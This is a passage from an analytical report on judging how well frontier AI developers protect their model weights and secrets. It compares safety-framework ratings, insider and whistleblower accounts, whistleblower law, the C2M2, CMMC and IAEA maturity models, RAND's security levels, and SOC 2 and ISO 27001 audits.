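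Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have reached 51 percent, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting measures a competitor had already promised.

The scores for security measures varied more than those for any other way of reducing risk:

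- Amazon scored 74 percent, with nearly three pages on its security infrastructure.
- Microsoft scored 49 percent.
- Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 percent. Both gave details for less capable models but much less for the most dangerous ones.
- Meta scored 10 percent.
- xAI and Naver scored 0.

Companies did even worse at showing that their measures were sufficient. Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less on this criterion, while Amazon scored 50 percent because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned having outsiders verify that their security met the required level, and each got 25 percent because its commitment was incomplete.

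A separate criterion measured whether companies had stated what their security should achieve. Meta scored 75 percent on this but 10 percent for describing its measures. Its framework indicates roughly who should have access, but not how the company keeps everyone else out. OpenAI scored 10 percent for its target and 40 percent for its measures, because its framework describes many protections without specifying which attackers they should stop.

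G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on security targets, with 90 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The high score may be deserved, but an organisation that advises on a document tends to include what it considers important.

Small differences in the scores mean little, because the study's figures are sometimes inconsistent. For example, G42's governance score is 38 percent in a table and 42 percent in the discussion. Anthropic's overall score of 34 percent therefore doesn't show that it manages risk better than OpenAI, which scored 33 percent.

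### Why grade the promises

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with excellent security and a short framework could score lower than one with poor security and a long framework. They also did not judge the quality of promised practices, so a company could score well for committing to an outside audit, then hire an auditor who knew little about AI. Companies also don't always keep their promises. xAI had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits.

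The researchers scored only frameworks because these contain continuing commitments, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once, and because including every publication would have favoured large companies that publish a lot. They chose practices that they believe companies should document publicly. They argue that any legal liability a detailed promise creates is the accountability a framework is meant to provide. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so that readers could disagree with particular scores.

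This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of what the public can hold a company to. It works less well for security than for areas such as governance, because attackers read the frameworks too. A company has a fair reason not to name the software that protects its weights, but it could publish how many people can access them, or how quickly it revokes leaked keys, without helping an attacker much.

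Commitments also now have more legal weight. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes false promises riskier, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

### The AI Safety Index

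The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

None of the indicators measures how well a company protects its model weights. The institute says it can't assess investment in this protection because companies rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. A company could assess those risks very well and still leave a storage bucket open. Even the bug bounty indicator covers rewards for finding problems in how AI models behave.

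The institute assesses security indirectly, through its grades for safety frameworks. Reviewers praised Google DeepMind's framework for linking its protections to RAND's security levels. But the institute took its indicators for these grades from SaferAI, so a company's poor results in the institute's and SaferAI's assessments are not independent.

The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. The other questions cover outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices, but 16 are about whistleblowing, such as:

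- Can the people who handle reports investigate senior managers without permission?
- Does the policy protect staff who go to a regulator or a journalist when internal channels fail?
- How soon must the company respond?
- Do employment or exit agreements contain clauses that could stop people from speaking about safety?

On the last question, OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public statements but not reports to regulators. Anthropic said its agreements contained no such restrictions.

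The questionnaire lists types of concern that a policy might cover, including breaches of the law, breaches of the company's framework and credible safety concerns, but it doesn't list security lapses separately. An engineer who found poorly protected weights would probably have to report the problem under one of the listed types. A breach of the framework would be easier to show if the framework made a specific promise about security.

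Companies with good policies did not always treat their staff well. The reviewers gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but lowered the grade because Meta had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. The enforcement is more informative than the questionnaire because it is something the company did.

The institute says that it must assume official reports are truthful and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also designed the index partly to reward openness. One indicator gives credit for completing the institute's questionnaire, and another for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. Neither indicator measures the quality of a company's security, though it may be reasonable to want companies to do both things.

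### The intrusion that OpenAI kept private

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 and also told its board, but it did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

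The newspaper relied on unnamed people who knew about the incident, but OpenAI's response confirmed that something had happened. How much the hacker took is less certain. Staff discussions can reveal training methods, so the theft may have mattered even though the weights were safe. OpenAI may also have been wrong about who was responsible, and law enforcement could have helped check.

The same report described a memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had sent to the board, warning that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said he had first shared the memo with colleagues and some of OpenAI's leaders, then sent it to board members after a major security incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning for going to the board.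 OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for leaking information, but he said managers told him the memo was a major reason.

OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his dismissal and disagreed with his description of its security. It said it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner, however, described an incident that happened while he worked there, so either there were two incidents or one side has the dates wrong.

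Aschenbrenner had first-hand knowledge of parts of the company, but he was not responsible for its security and may not have known about all its defences. He had a dispute with OpenAI and strong views on competition with China, and he later started an investment firm based on his forecasts for AI. He wrote the memo before OpenAI dismissed him, so resentment about the dismissal can't explain it, though it could have affected how he described events afterwards. If OpenAI published the memo, outsiders could compare its specific complaints with what the company later fixed.

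### What other insiders have described

William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

Saunders's testimony to Congress is among the strongest insider evidence about a developer's protection of its weights. He gave his name, described access that he said he had himself, and would have faced legal risk if he had knowingly lied. But he favoured regulation and had left the company critical of its approach to safety. He did not claim that anyone had stolen a model. His account ends in early 2024, so it can't show whether the vulnerabilities remain.

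Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises on AI risk, collected accounts from more people but revealed less about each person. It spoke to more than 200 people for *Defense in Depth*, a report commissioned by the US State Department and published in March 2024. Gladstone reported that many technical staff at leading developers privately thought their employers' security was inadequate against a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their technology.

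The 200 people included government officials and outside experts, so they are not a sample of laboratory staff. Anonymity probably made some of them more candid, but it prevents readers from judging how much each knew about security or whether several were repeating the same story. Gladstone also argued for strict government control of advanced AI, which gave it a reason to emphasise alarming answers. Still, the staff's general view agrees with RAND's conclusion that the most capable states are very hard to stop.

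A second Gladstone report, from April 2025, included a more specific claim. According to TIME, a former OpenAI researcher described a vulnerability that somebody had reported on the company's internal chat system but that remained unrepaired for months. OpenAI replied that it was unclear what the claims referred to, but that they appeared outdated. The chat messages, if they still exist, would show how long the repair took. The claim resembles Saunders's testimony, but readers can't tell whether the two accounts describe the same vulnerability or even come from the same person. The complaints by OpenAI staff that became public in November 2026 raise a similar problem, because several people may have been objecting to one lapse.

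Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data without adequate controls, that an internal test had revealed this, and that managers retaliated when he reported it. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and his claims were distorted. Baig had first-hand knowledge but also a financial interest in winning. A lawsuit can be better evidence than an interview because a court can order the company to produce documents, such as the results of that test. His claims concern WhatsApp rather than Meta's AI models, so they are more relevant to the company's general access controls than to its protection of model weights.

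These accounts come disproportionately from OpenAI staff and from people who had left their company, often unhappily. Satisfied employees have little reason to contact a journalist or a senator. Silence from staff at other companies is weak evidence of good security, because former employees may fear legal action or the loss of their shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take away former employees' vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. An assessor who could choose employees at random and interview them in confidence would avoid much of this selection bias.

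### Who the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many security lapses don't break any law. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise risk-related concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

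SB 53 now protects employees of AI developers in California if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of the most serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

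A security engineer who guards model weights may well qualify, but a web developer who notices an open folder of customer files probably doesn't. The law also defines catastrophe narrowly, requiring a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Few of the exposures and leaked keys at AI developers come close to that threshold.

Because companies must follow their published frameworks, these employees can also report violations of them. If a company promises that only 50 people can access its weights and an engineer in a covered job finds that 300 can, she can report a breach of the law without proving that a catastrophe is likely. A breach would be much harder to show if the company had promised only "appropriate" access. California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute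 or regulation, so a company's failure to notify people about stolen personal data could qualify. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist first.

The EU protects whistleblowers more broadly in some respects. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately against theft, so poor protection of weights can be illegal. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. The rules protect current and former employees and contractors, and allow them to go public in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. But most employees of the leading American developers work outside the EU and may not be protected.

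US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a security failure that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if the failure broke no law. Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies is close to the kind of warning the bill describes.

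## Maturity models from energy, defence and nuclear power

Electricity companies, weapons makers and nuclear plants also hold things that hostile states want to steal or sabotage, and each of these industries has a published method for rating how well an organisation protects what it holds. An assessor could apply any of the three methods to an AI developer, but each would produce a different kind of result. Experience in the defence industry shows that a company's rating of its own security may mean little.

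### Where maturity levels come from

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted a better way to choose software suppliers, because many projects were late and full of faults. Watts Humphrey and his colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed judging suppliers by how they worked rather than what they promised. Their Capability Maturity Model, published in 1991, had five levels. At level 1, a project succeeds if it happens to have talented people. At level 2 the organisation can repeat earlier successes, at level 3 all its teams follow a standard process, at level 4 it measures that process, and at level 5 it uses the measurements to improve it.

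There is some evidence that maturity models worked for software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 products from one company and found fewer defects in those made at higher levels of maturity. But nobody was hunting for those defects to exploit them. A process that removes 95 percent of defects makes a product much better for customers, but a thief may need only one of the defects that remain.

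### Energy: ten domains and a cumulative level

The US Department of Energy created the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) with electricity companies in 2012, and other industries now use it too. According to the department, the current version has more than 350 practices in ten domains. The examples in this table illustrate what each domain could cover at an AI developer.

| C2M2 domain | Example at an AI developer |
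|---|---|
| Asset, change and configuration management | Listing every server, including old test machines |
| Threat and vulnerability management | Repairing known flaws in rented computing clusters |
| Risk management | Deciding which leaks would do the most harm |
| Identity and access management | Issuing and cancelling keys |
| Situational awareness | Collecting logs and watching for unusual use |
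| Event and incident response, continuity of operations | Deciding who can halt a test after an alert |
| Third-party risk management | Checking a contractor's test environment |
| Workforce management | Vetting and training researchers |
| Cybersecurity architecture | Separating model weights from office computers |
| Cybersecurity program management | Giving the security team a budget and senior support |

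Each practice belongs to one of three levels. At level 1 an organisation does the basic things, even if it does them informally. At level 2 its practices are more complete, and it also has written procedures and enough money and staff. At level 3 it has policies, names the people responsible, makes sure they have the right skills, and checks whether the practices work. An organisation that hasn't reached level 1 is at level 0.

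Staff rate each C2M2 practice as fully, largely, partially or not implemented, and only "fully" and "largely" count as implemented. An organisation reaches a level in a domain when it has implemented every practice at that level and all lower levels. Industrial Cyber's *DOE rolls out version 2.1 of its C2M2 model* explains that the levels apply separately to each domain, so an organisation could be at level 3 in one domain and level 1 in another. C2M2 therefore produces ten results rather than one grade, and an organisation can reasonably aim lower in domains that matter less to it.

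The cumulative rule prevents a long list of advanced practices from hiding a missing basic one. It also discards information, because an organisation that lacks one basic practice gets the same level 0 as one that lacks all of them. The result depends heavily on whether practices are rated "partially" or "largely" implemented, and a team eager to reach the next level can rate itself generously.

### Defence: 110 requirements and a points score

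The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which store sensitive military information on their own computers. Its inspector general found in 2019 that they did not consistently protect that information as their contracts required. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office:

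- Level 1 is for companies that hold ordinary contract information that the government does not intend to publish. They must meet 15 requirements and assess themselves every year.
- Level 2 is for companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret, such as some engineering drawings. They must meet 110 requirements. Every three years they either assess themselves or, if the information is defence-related, undergo an assessment by an accredited outside company.
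- Level 3 is for companies that hold the most critical CUI. They must meet 24 further requirements, aimed at skilled and persistent attackers, and the Pentagon's own assessors check them every three years.

Despite its name, CMMC no longer measures maturity in Humphrey's sense. The original 2020 version had five levels and rated how firmly a company had established its practices. The Pentagon dropped that rating when it cut the levels to three in 2021. CMMC is now a checklist whose length depends on how sensitive the information is.

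The 110 requirements at level 2 come from a NIST standard, SP 800-171. A company starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on how much the failure would help an attacker. Of the requirements, 44 are worth 5 points, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. The remaining requirement, a written plan describing the system, has no points because nobody can score a company without one. A company that had the plan but met no other requirement would score −203.

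Only two requirements allow partial credit. One is multifactor authentication, which means users need something besides a password to log in. A company loses five points if it lacks multifactor authentication, but only three if it requires it for administrators and remote users and not for everyone else.

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) rates confidence in a company's score as "Low" if the company assessed itself, and higher if the department's own assessors did the scoring.

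### The suspension of outside assessments

Self-assessment became a condition of some defence contracts on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were due to follow a year later, and few companies at level 2 would have avoided them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2* (2025). But on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended this second phase and began a review. Byte Back (2026) reports that officials were also told to remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts, and a binding instruction of 3 September confirmed this. Companies must still assess themselves, and the Pentagon still carries out selected checks.

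Cost was the main reason for the suspension. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Pentagon cited US Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If those figures are right, a business that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds as much. Much of the expense would then come from meeting and documenting the requirements, which the suspension leaves in force.

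CMMC also had too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put the number at around 100, when experts thought the programme needed thousands. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if the private sector couldn't supply enough assessors.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, objected on more principled grounds in September that "compliance doesn't equal security." She called compliance a check at one point in time, and SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that she wanted a more dynamic system. Her criticism of an assessment every three years is fair, but it is a weaker argument for relying on self-assessments, which are no more continuous and less thoroughly checked.

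A Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in effect when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

CMMC applies to an AI developer only if the developer handles this kind of information for a defence contract, and it covers only the systems that hold or protect that information. A developer could therefore build a small, separate network for its military work and get a perfect score without anyone checking the servers that hold its model weights.

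### Nuclear power: assessing attitudes

Neither C2M2 nor CMMC does much to assess whether staff take security seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that promotes and monitors peaceful nuclear technology, has a method for this. It assesses nuclear security culture, meaning the beliefs, attitudes and behaviour through which people and organisations support security. The IAEA published a model of this culture in 2008 and detailed self-assessment guidance in 2017.

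According to the IAEA's model, good security behaviour starts with the beliefs that there is a credible threat and that security matters. Staff who don't hold these beliefs will treat a locked door as an inconvenience. The model also covers management systems, such as training and clear responsibilities, and the behaviour of leaders and staff. Each part has indicators that an assessor can check, such as whether managers obey the rules they set for others.

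A facility forms an assessment team and uses four methods:

1. In an anonymous survey, staff say how far they agree with statements based on the indicators. The team compares departments and ranks, since a good average could hide one group that ignores the rules.
2. In interviews, the team asks why people answered as they did. If researchers gave low marks for reporting problems, an interviewer might learn that the last person to report one got the blame.
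3. In a document review, the team reads policies, training records, incident logs and earlier findings. These show what the organisation intended and what it wrote down.
4. By observation, the team learns what people actually do, such as holding a secure door open for a colleague.

The methods are most useful when their results conflict. Suppose 90 percent of an AI developer's researchers say they would report a leaked key, but the incident log contains no such reports for a year in which an outside scan found twelve leaks. The team should find out whether the researchers missed the leaks or noticed them but didn't report them. At xAI, a document review would have found the rule on approving changes to Grok's instructions, and watching an employee make a change would have shown that nothing enforced the rule.

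The IAEA intends the results to help facilities improve, so there is no pass mark and a facility compares itself mainly with its own earlier results. This makes staff more likely to answer candidly, but it makes the method less useful to outsiders. Staff may still give the answers they think managers want, particularly in a small team where anonymity is hard to protect. A facility's culture score is also hard to validate, because thefts of nuclear material are rare.

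Formal compliance can coexist with a bad culture. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance procedures. That was a failure of safety rather than security, but it resembles OpenAI's failure in July 2026 to tell the leaders who restarted the hacking tests what its staff had seen.

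### One invented developer, two scores

Imagine a developer with 300 staff that has spent heavily on logins. Each person and program has its own account, everyone logs in with a hardware device, and only people who need administrator access have it. But when a contractor leaves or a project ends, nobody removes the account. These are some of the practices in C2M2's identity and access domain, in simplified form:

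| Practice | Level | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|
| Create identities for the people and programs that need access | 1 | Fully |
| Issue them credentials | 1 | Fully |
| Remove identities that nobody needs any more | 1 | Not |
| Limit powerful credentials to the work that requires them | 2 | Fully |
| Require stronger logins for high-risk access | 2 | Fully |
| Remove unneeded identities within a set time | 2 | Not |
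| Require multifactor authentication for all access, where feasible | 3 | Fully |

The developer has fully implemented five of the seven practices, including one at level 3, but its level for the whole domain is 0. If an engineer started deleting old accounts, even irregularly, the domain would rise to level 1, assuming the developer met the other level 1 practices. Level 2 would also require a deadline for removing accounts, a written procedure and the rest of the level 2 practices.

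Under CMMC, the developer loses five points for failing to protect its systems when people leave and one point for not disabling inactive accounts. If it meets every other requirement, it scores 104 out of 110, which looks excellent. A strict assessor might also count former contractors as unauthorised users and deduct another five points, leaving 99.

The developer would still fail, despite its score of 104. CMMC lets a company pass conditionally with a score of at least 88 if it fixes the remaining problems within 180 days, but with few exceptions it can postpone only one-point requirements. A company that lacked 20 one-point requirements could pass conditionally with a score of 90, so ranking the two companies by score would put the one that fails first.

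On both scales, the forgotten accounts count the same whether they give access to something trivial, such as the canteen menu, or to the model weights, though access to the weights would be far more serious for the developer. An assessor therefore needs to know which practices are unmet and which systems they affect, as well as the score.

### How far to trust a self-score

The average score reported by American defence contractors rose from −25 in 2022 to −12 in 2024, +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The figures come from an annual survey for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. A score of +51 is 59 points below the maximum of 110. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, a contractor with that score fails at least 12 of them.

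Over the same period, contractors became less confident in their scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 65 percent of the 302 contractors in the 2026 survey were extremely or very confident that their scores were accurate, down from 89 percent a year earlier and 94 percent in 2024. Contractors may have knowingly inflated their scores to win contracts. Or they may have come to understand the requirements better and seen where they had scored themselves too generously, which would mean their earlier confidence was misplaced. The second explanation has some support, because contractors in the same survey also reported less difficulty understanding the requirements.

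Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* found much higher confidence, with 96 percent of contractors saying they thought their score would survive scrutiny. Only 29 percent had both an up-to-date submission and a government-authorised platform to support it. Kiteworks sells such a platform, and a contractor that keeps its sensitive files off the cloud may not need one, so the 29 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem.

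Direct comparisons of self-scores with outside checks would be better evidence, but few are public. HCRS (2023), a firm that sells compliance help, relayed a claim by the company FutureFeed that Pentagon audits had found errors at 75 percent of the contractors that said they met every requirement. The claim is second-hand and both companies benefit from it, so it's best treated as a lead to check with the Pentagon.

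Private assessors have also found large gaps. None of the contractors described in Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* met all the requirements of the NIST standard, and the average contractor met only 39 percent. That would be a score of about −81 if the unmet requirements were spread evenly across the point values. These contractors knew about the rules and wanted to comply, so the rest of the industry may well have been worse at the time.

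More recent results are better but still suggest that companies misjudge their readiness. MeriTalk reports that 63 percent of the contractors in the CyberSheath survey that had undergone an outside assessment said they had passed on the first attempt. Nearly all of the assessed contractors had hired outside help to prepare, yet more than a third failed at first. Companies that volunteer for assessment early are also probably among the best prepared.

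Reporting a false security score can be expensive. In November 2026 two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle US government allegations that they had claimed payment despite knowing they had not met cybersecurity requirements. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the allegations included missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and the use of a cloud supplier without checking its security, but no particular breach.

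The government alleged that the problems lasted from January 2018 to October 2024, and Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) notes that a whistleblower had filed a lawsuit making similar claims. The settlement is not a court finding that the allegations were true, but if they were, the companies' own paperwork hid the problems for years. An AI developer's self-assessment would deserve even less trust than a defence contractor's, unless a false answer also had legal consequences and someone inside the company was free to report it.

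### Whether maturity prevents breaches

Very little public evidence links a higher C2M2 or CMMC level to fewer breaches. The Department of Energy had received more than 3,500 requests for one version of its C2M2 tool by December 2025, but the organisations that use C2M2 generally don't publish their results. Researchers would need to see both those results and later breaches to compare them. The Pentagon developed outcome-based measures for CMMC after GAO recommended them in 2021, but the suspension has since delayed the outside scores that would make a comparison with breaches worthwhile.

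The best evidence is about particular practices. In the Marsh McLennan insurance data, organisations that fixed known flaws quickly had fewer incidents, which supports at least part of C2M2's vulnerability domain. The British government reports that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92 percent fewer insurance claims, though some of that difference may be because careful organisations are more likely to seek certification.

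A convincing study would follow externally assessed organisations for several years and have the same investigators look for intrusions at all of them. Without shared investigators, differences in how well organisations detect breaches would distort the comparison. As with outside scores, the evidence would have to come from other industries.

### RAND's levels rate the attacker

RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) depend on the attackers a developer could stop, however it organises its work. Its 2024 report describes each class of attacker by roughly what it could spend on one operation:

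| Level | Strongest attacker the system should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
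| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

A developer can do very well on C2M2 and badly on this scale. Suppose it reaches level 3 in all ten domains, with written procedures, trained staff and regular reviews, but hundreds of researchers need direct access to the weights for their work. A foreign intelligence service could recruit one of them to copy the weights, even though the developer follows every C2M2 practice. The developer would not have reached SL3, which requires that no single insider can take the weights.

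A developer with low maturity ratings can also protect its weights well. A laboratory of 20 people might keep its weights on machines with no internet connection, in a guarded room that nobody can enter alone, but have no written procedures, no list of its other servers, and a website that leaks customers' email addresses. It would be at level 0 in several C2M2 domains, yet its weights might withstand some quite capable attackers. That protection probably wouldn't last if it depended on one engineer who could leave next month, and maturity models are good at finding this kind of weakness.

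Some of RAND's recommended measures have no close equivalent in an ordinary maturity model. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection can carry only 1 gigabyte a day, copying them would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, even for a thief with full control of the computers inside. This protects weights very well, but it wouldn't stop a thief from sending out a training secret that fits in a short message.

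Nobody can directly test the upper levels of RAND's scale, which is its weakness. A developer can hire ten skilled people for three months to see whether it has reached SL3, but it can't hire 1,000 people for several years to test those upper levels. A claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 therefore depends mostly on experts' judgement of the developer's security design, whereas anyone with access can check whether a company removes old accounts.

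Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, suggest combining a functional approach, which lists the activities that every organisation needs, with a threat-based approach, which starts from what attackers do. They warn that a functional list makes it hard to tell which activities matter most or whether they cover the threats, while a threat-based list covers only deliberate attacks. C2M2 is close to the functional approach, and RAND's levels are closer to the threat-based one. Both approaches are useful for a problem like an open storage bucket, because the mistake needs no attacker but the damage may depend on who finds the bucket.

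### Models made for AI

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Since then, the security specialists and AI researchers of the SL5 Task Force have been working on designs for that level, covering hardware, networks, buildings, staff and suppliers. Much of this would take years to build, so a developer that waited until it needed SL5 would start too late. Anthropic's research projects on resisting the best-resourced attackers have a similar purpose. This preparatory work does not show what level any developer has reached.

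OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common security flaws in websites, released its AI Maturity Assessment in 2025. It adapts OWASP's earlier maturity model for software security and has eight domains: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each practice has three maturity levels and two strands, one for creating and promoting it and one for measuring and improving it. An organisation can answer yes-or-no questions for a quick assessment or gather evidence for a more thorough one.

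This model is broader than C2M2. It covers fairness and transparency as well as security, and is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. A developer could raise its overall score by publishing better ethical principles while its keys stayed in public code, so an assessor interested in security should look at the scores for the separate domains. The model is also too new to know whether its levels predict incidents, and an organisation that assesses itself has the same temptation as a defence contractor to score itself too highly.

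General models have also started to take account of AI. Security Magazine reports that the Department of Energy considered developments in AI and cloud computing when it updated C2M2 in 2022. The update predates the attacks by AI agents in 2026. Ee and colleagues called for a detailed catalogue of security measures for advanced AI, comparable to NIST's list of about 1,000 measures for ordinary systems. They also examined the voluntary commitments that leading developers made in July 2023 and found room for better incident response and for pre-deployment reviews based on the results of risk assessments. Developers' failures in 2025 and 2026 suggest that both areas needed improvement.

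### How well the comparison fits AI developers

The argument for borrowing these models is strongest for ordinary lapses. AI developers, power companies and defence contractors all forget old accounts, misconfigure software and trust suppliers they haven't checked. The alleged cloud problem at ILC is much like the supplier problems at AI developers. C2M2 has been used and revised for more than ten years, and a new model designed for AI would need a long time to catch up. Even if a developer considers its work unique, it should be able to list its servers or explain why it can't.

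A better objection is that AI developers change their systems faster than power companies do. A power station may use the same equipment for decades, and its owner can plan changes months ahead. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were creating training environments faster than the company could review them. The results of a C2M2 workshop held in January could be out of date by March, and the model was last revised in 2022. But the basic practices change much more slowly than the systems they protect. Removing a former contractor's account was good advice in 2012 and still is, and a developer that makes more changes has a greater need for a list of what it is running. Assessors should respond to the faster pace mainly by checking more often, preferably with automatic tests.

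Research culture is harder to accommodate. Nuclear plants and weapons makers can restrict information to those who need it, while AI researchers often make progress by reading one another's code and discussing unfinished ideas. A rule that slowed this down might harm a developer more than some of the leaks it prevented. Defence contractors face a somewhat similar problem. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* describes testimony that unclear labels force companies to protect whole packages of files when only a few are sensitive. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer, said that engineers can't cut the secret parts out of a drawing and still use it. A training method scattered across code, chat messages and people's memories is probably even harder to label. Developers would have to decide what they most need to protect before a score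 for protecting it would be of much use.

The nuclear comparison also has limits. Kierans and colleagues agree with critics that AI lacks the central control and clear physical constraints of nuclear weapons, so they compare it with civilian nuclear power instead, but they acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are still less clear for AI. They describe three views on how much to borrow: that existing controls need only minor changes, that they work if developers add continuous monitoring after release, and that each kind of harm needs its own set of tools. Kierans and colleagues favour the last view. This seems right for security, since methods for finding forgotten accounts have little in common with methods for stopping a foreign intelligence service.

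The lack of a settled regulator is as much an obstacle here as for compulsory attack tests, since nobody can make an AI developer undergo a C2M2 or SL assessment and act on the result. That power isn't always enough, since the Pentagon had it and still suspended outside assessments four months before they were due. Kierans and colleagues point to other sources of pressure in the nuclear industry, where insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look beyond minimum compliance. They also note that a nuclear operator can be liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate. If courts applied the same principle to stolen model weights, a developer would have a strong financial reason to get an accurate assessment of its security.

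## Audits with access to the inside of the company

An auditor with inside access can compare a company's rules with its records. If a developer claims that former contractors lose their access within a day, the auditor can check when each contractor left and when their account was disabled. How much an audit proves depends on who chose the systems it covered, what the auditor could see, and how long ago the audit ended.

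### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

SOC 2 is a common type of security audit among technology companies. An accounting firm examines a company's controls and writes a report, following a scheme from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as privacy or keeping its service available. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

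Suppose a developer requires managers to review everyone's access to customer data each quarter. For a SOC 2 Type I report, the auditor checks that the company has this rule and has set up the review. For a Type II report, the auditor asks for the records and might discover that managers skipped a quarter. The report lists such failures, but the auditor can still give a favourable overall opinion if the failures seem minor. Companies usually show the full report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement, so a member of the public who sees a SOC 2 badge on a website doesn't learn what went wrong.

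ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls, make people responsible for them, and correct what fails. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit each year. A certificate is good evidence that the company has a procedure for managing security, but weak evidence that any particular server is secure.

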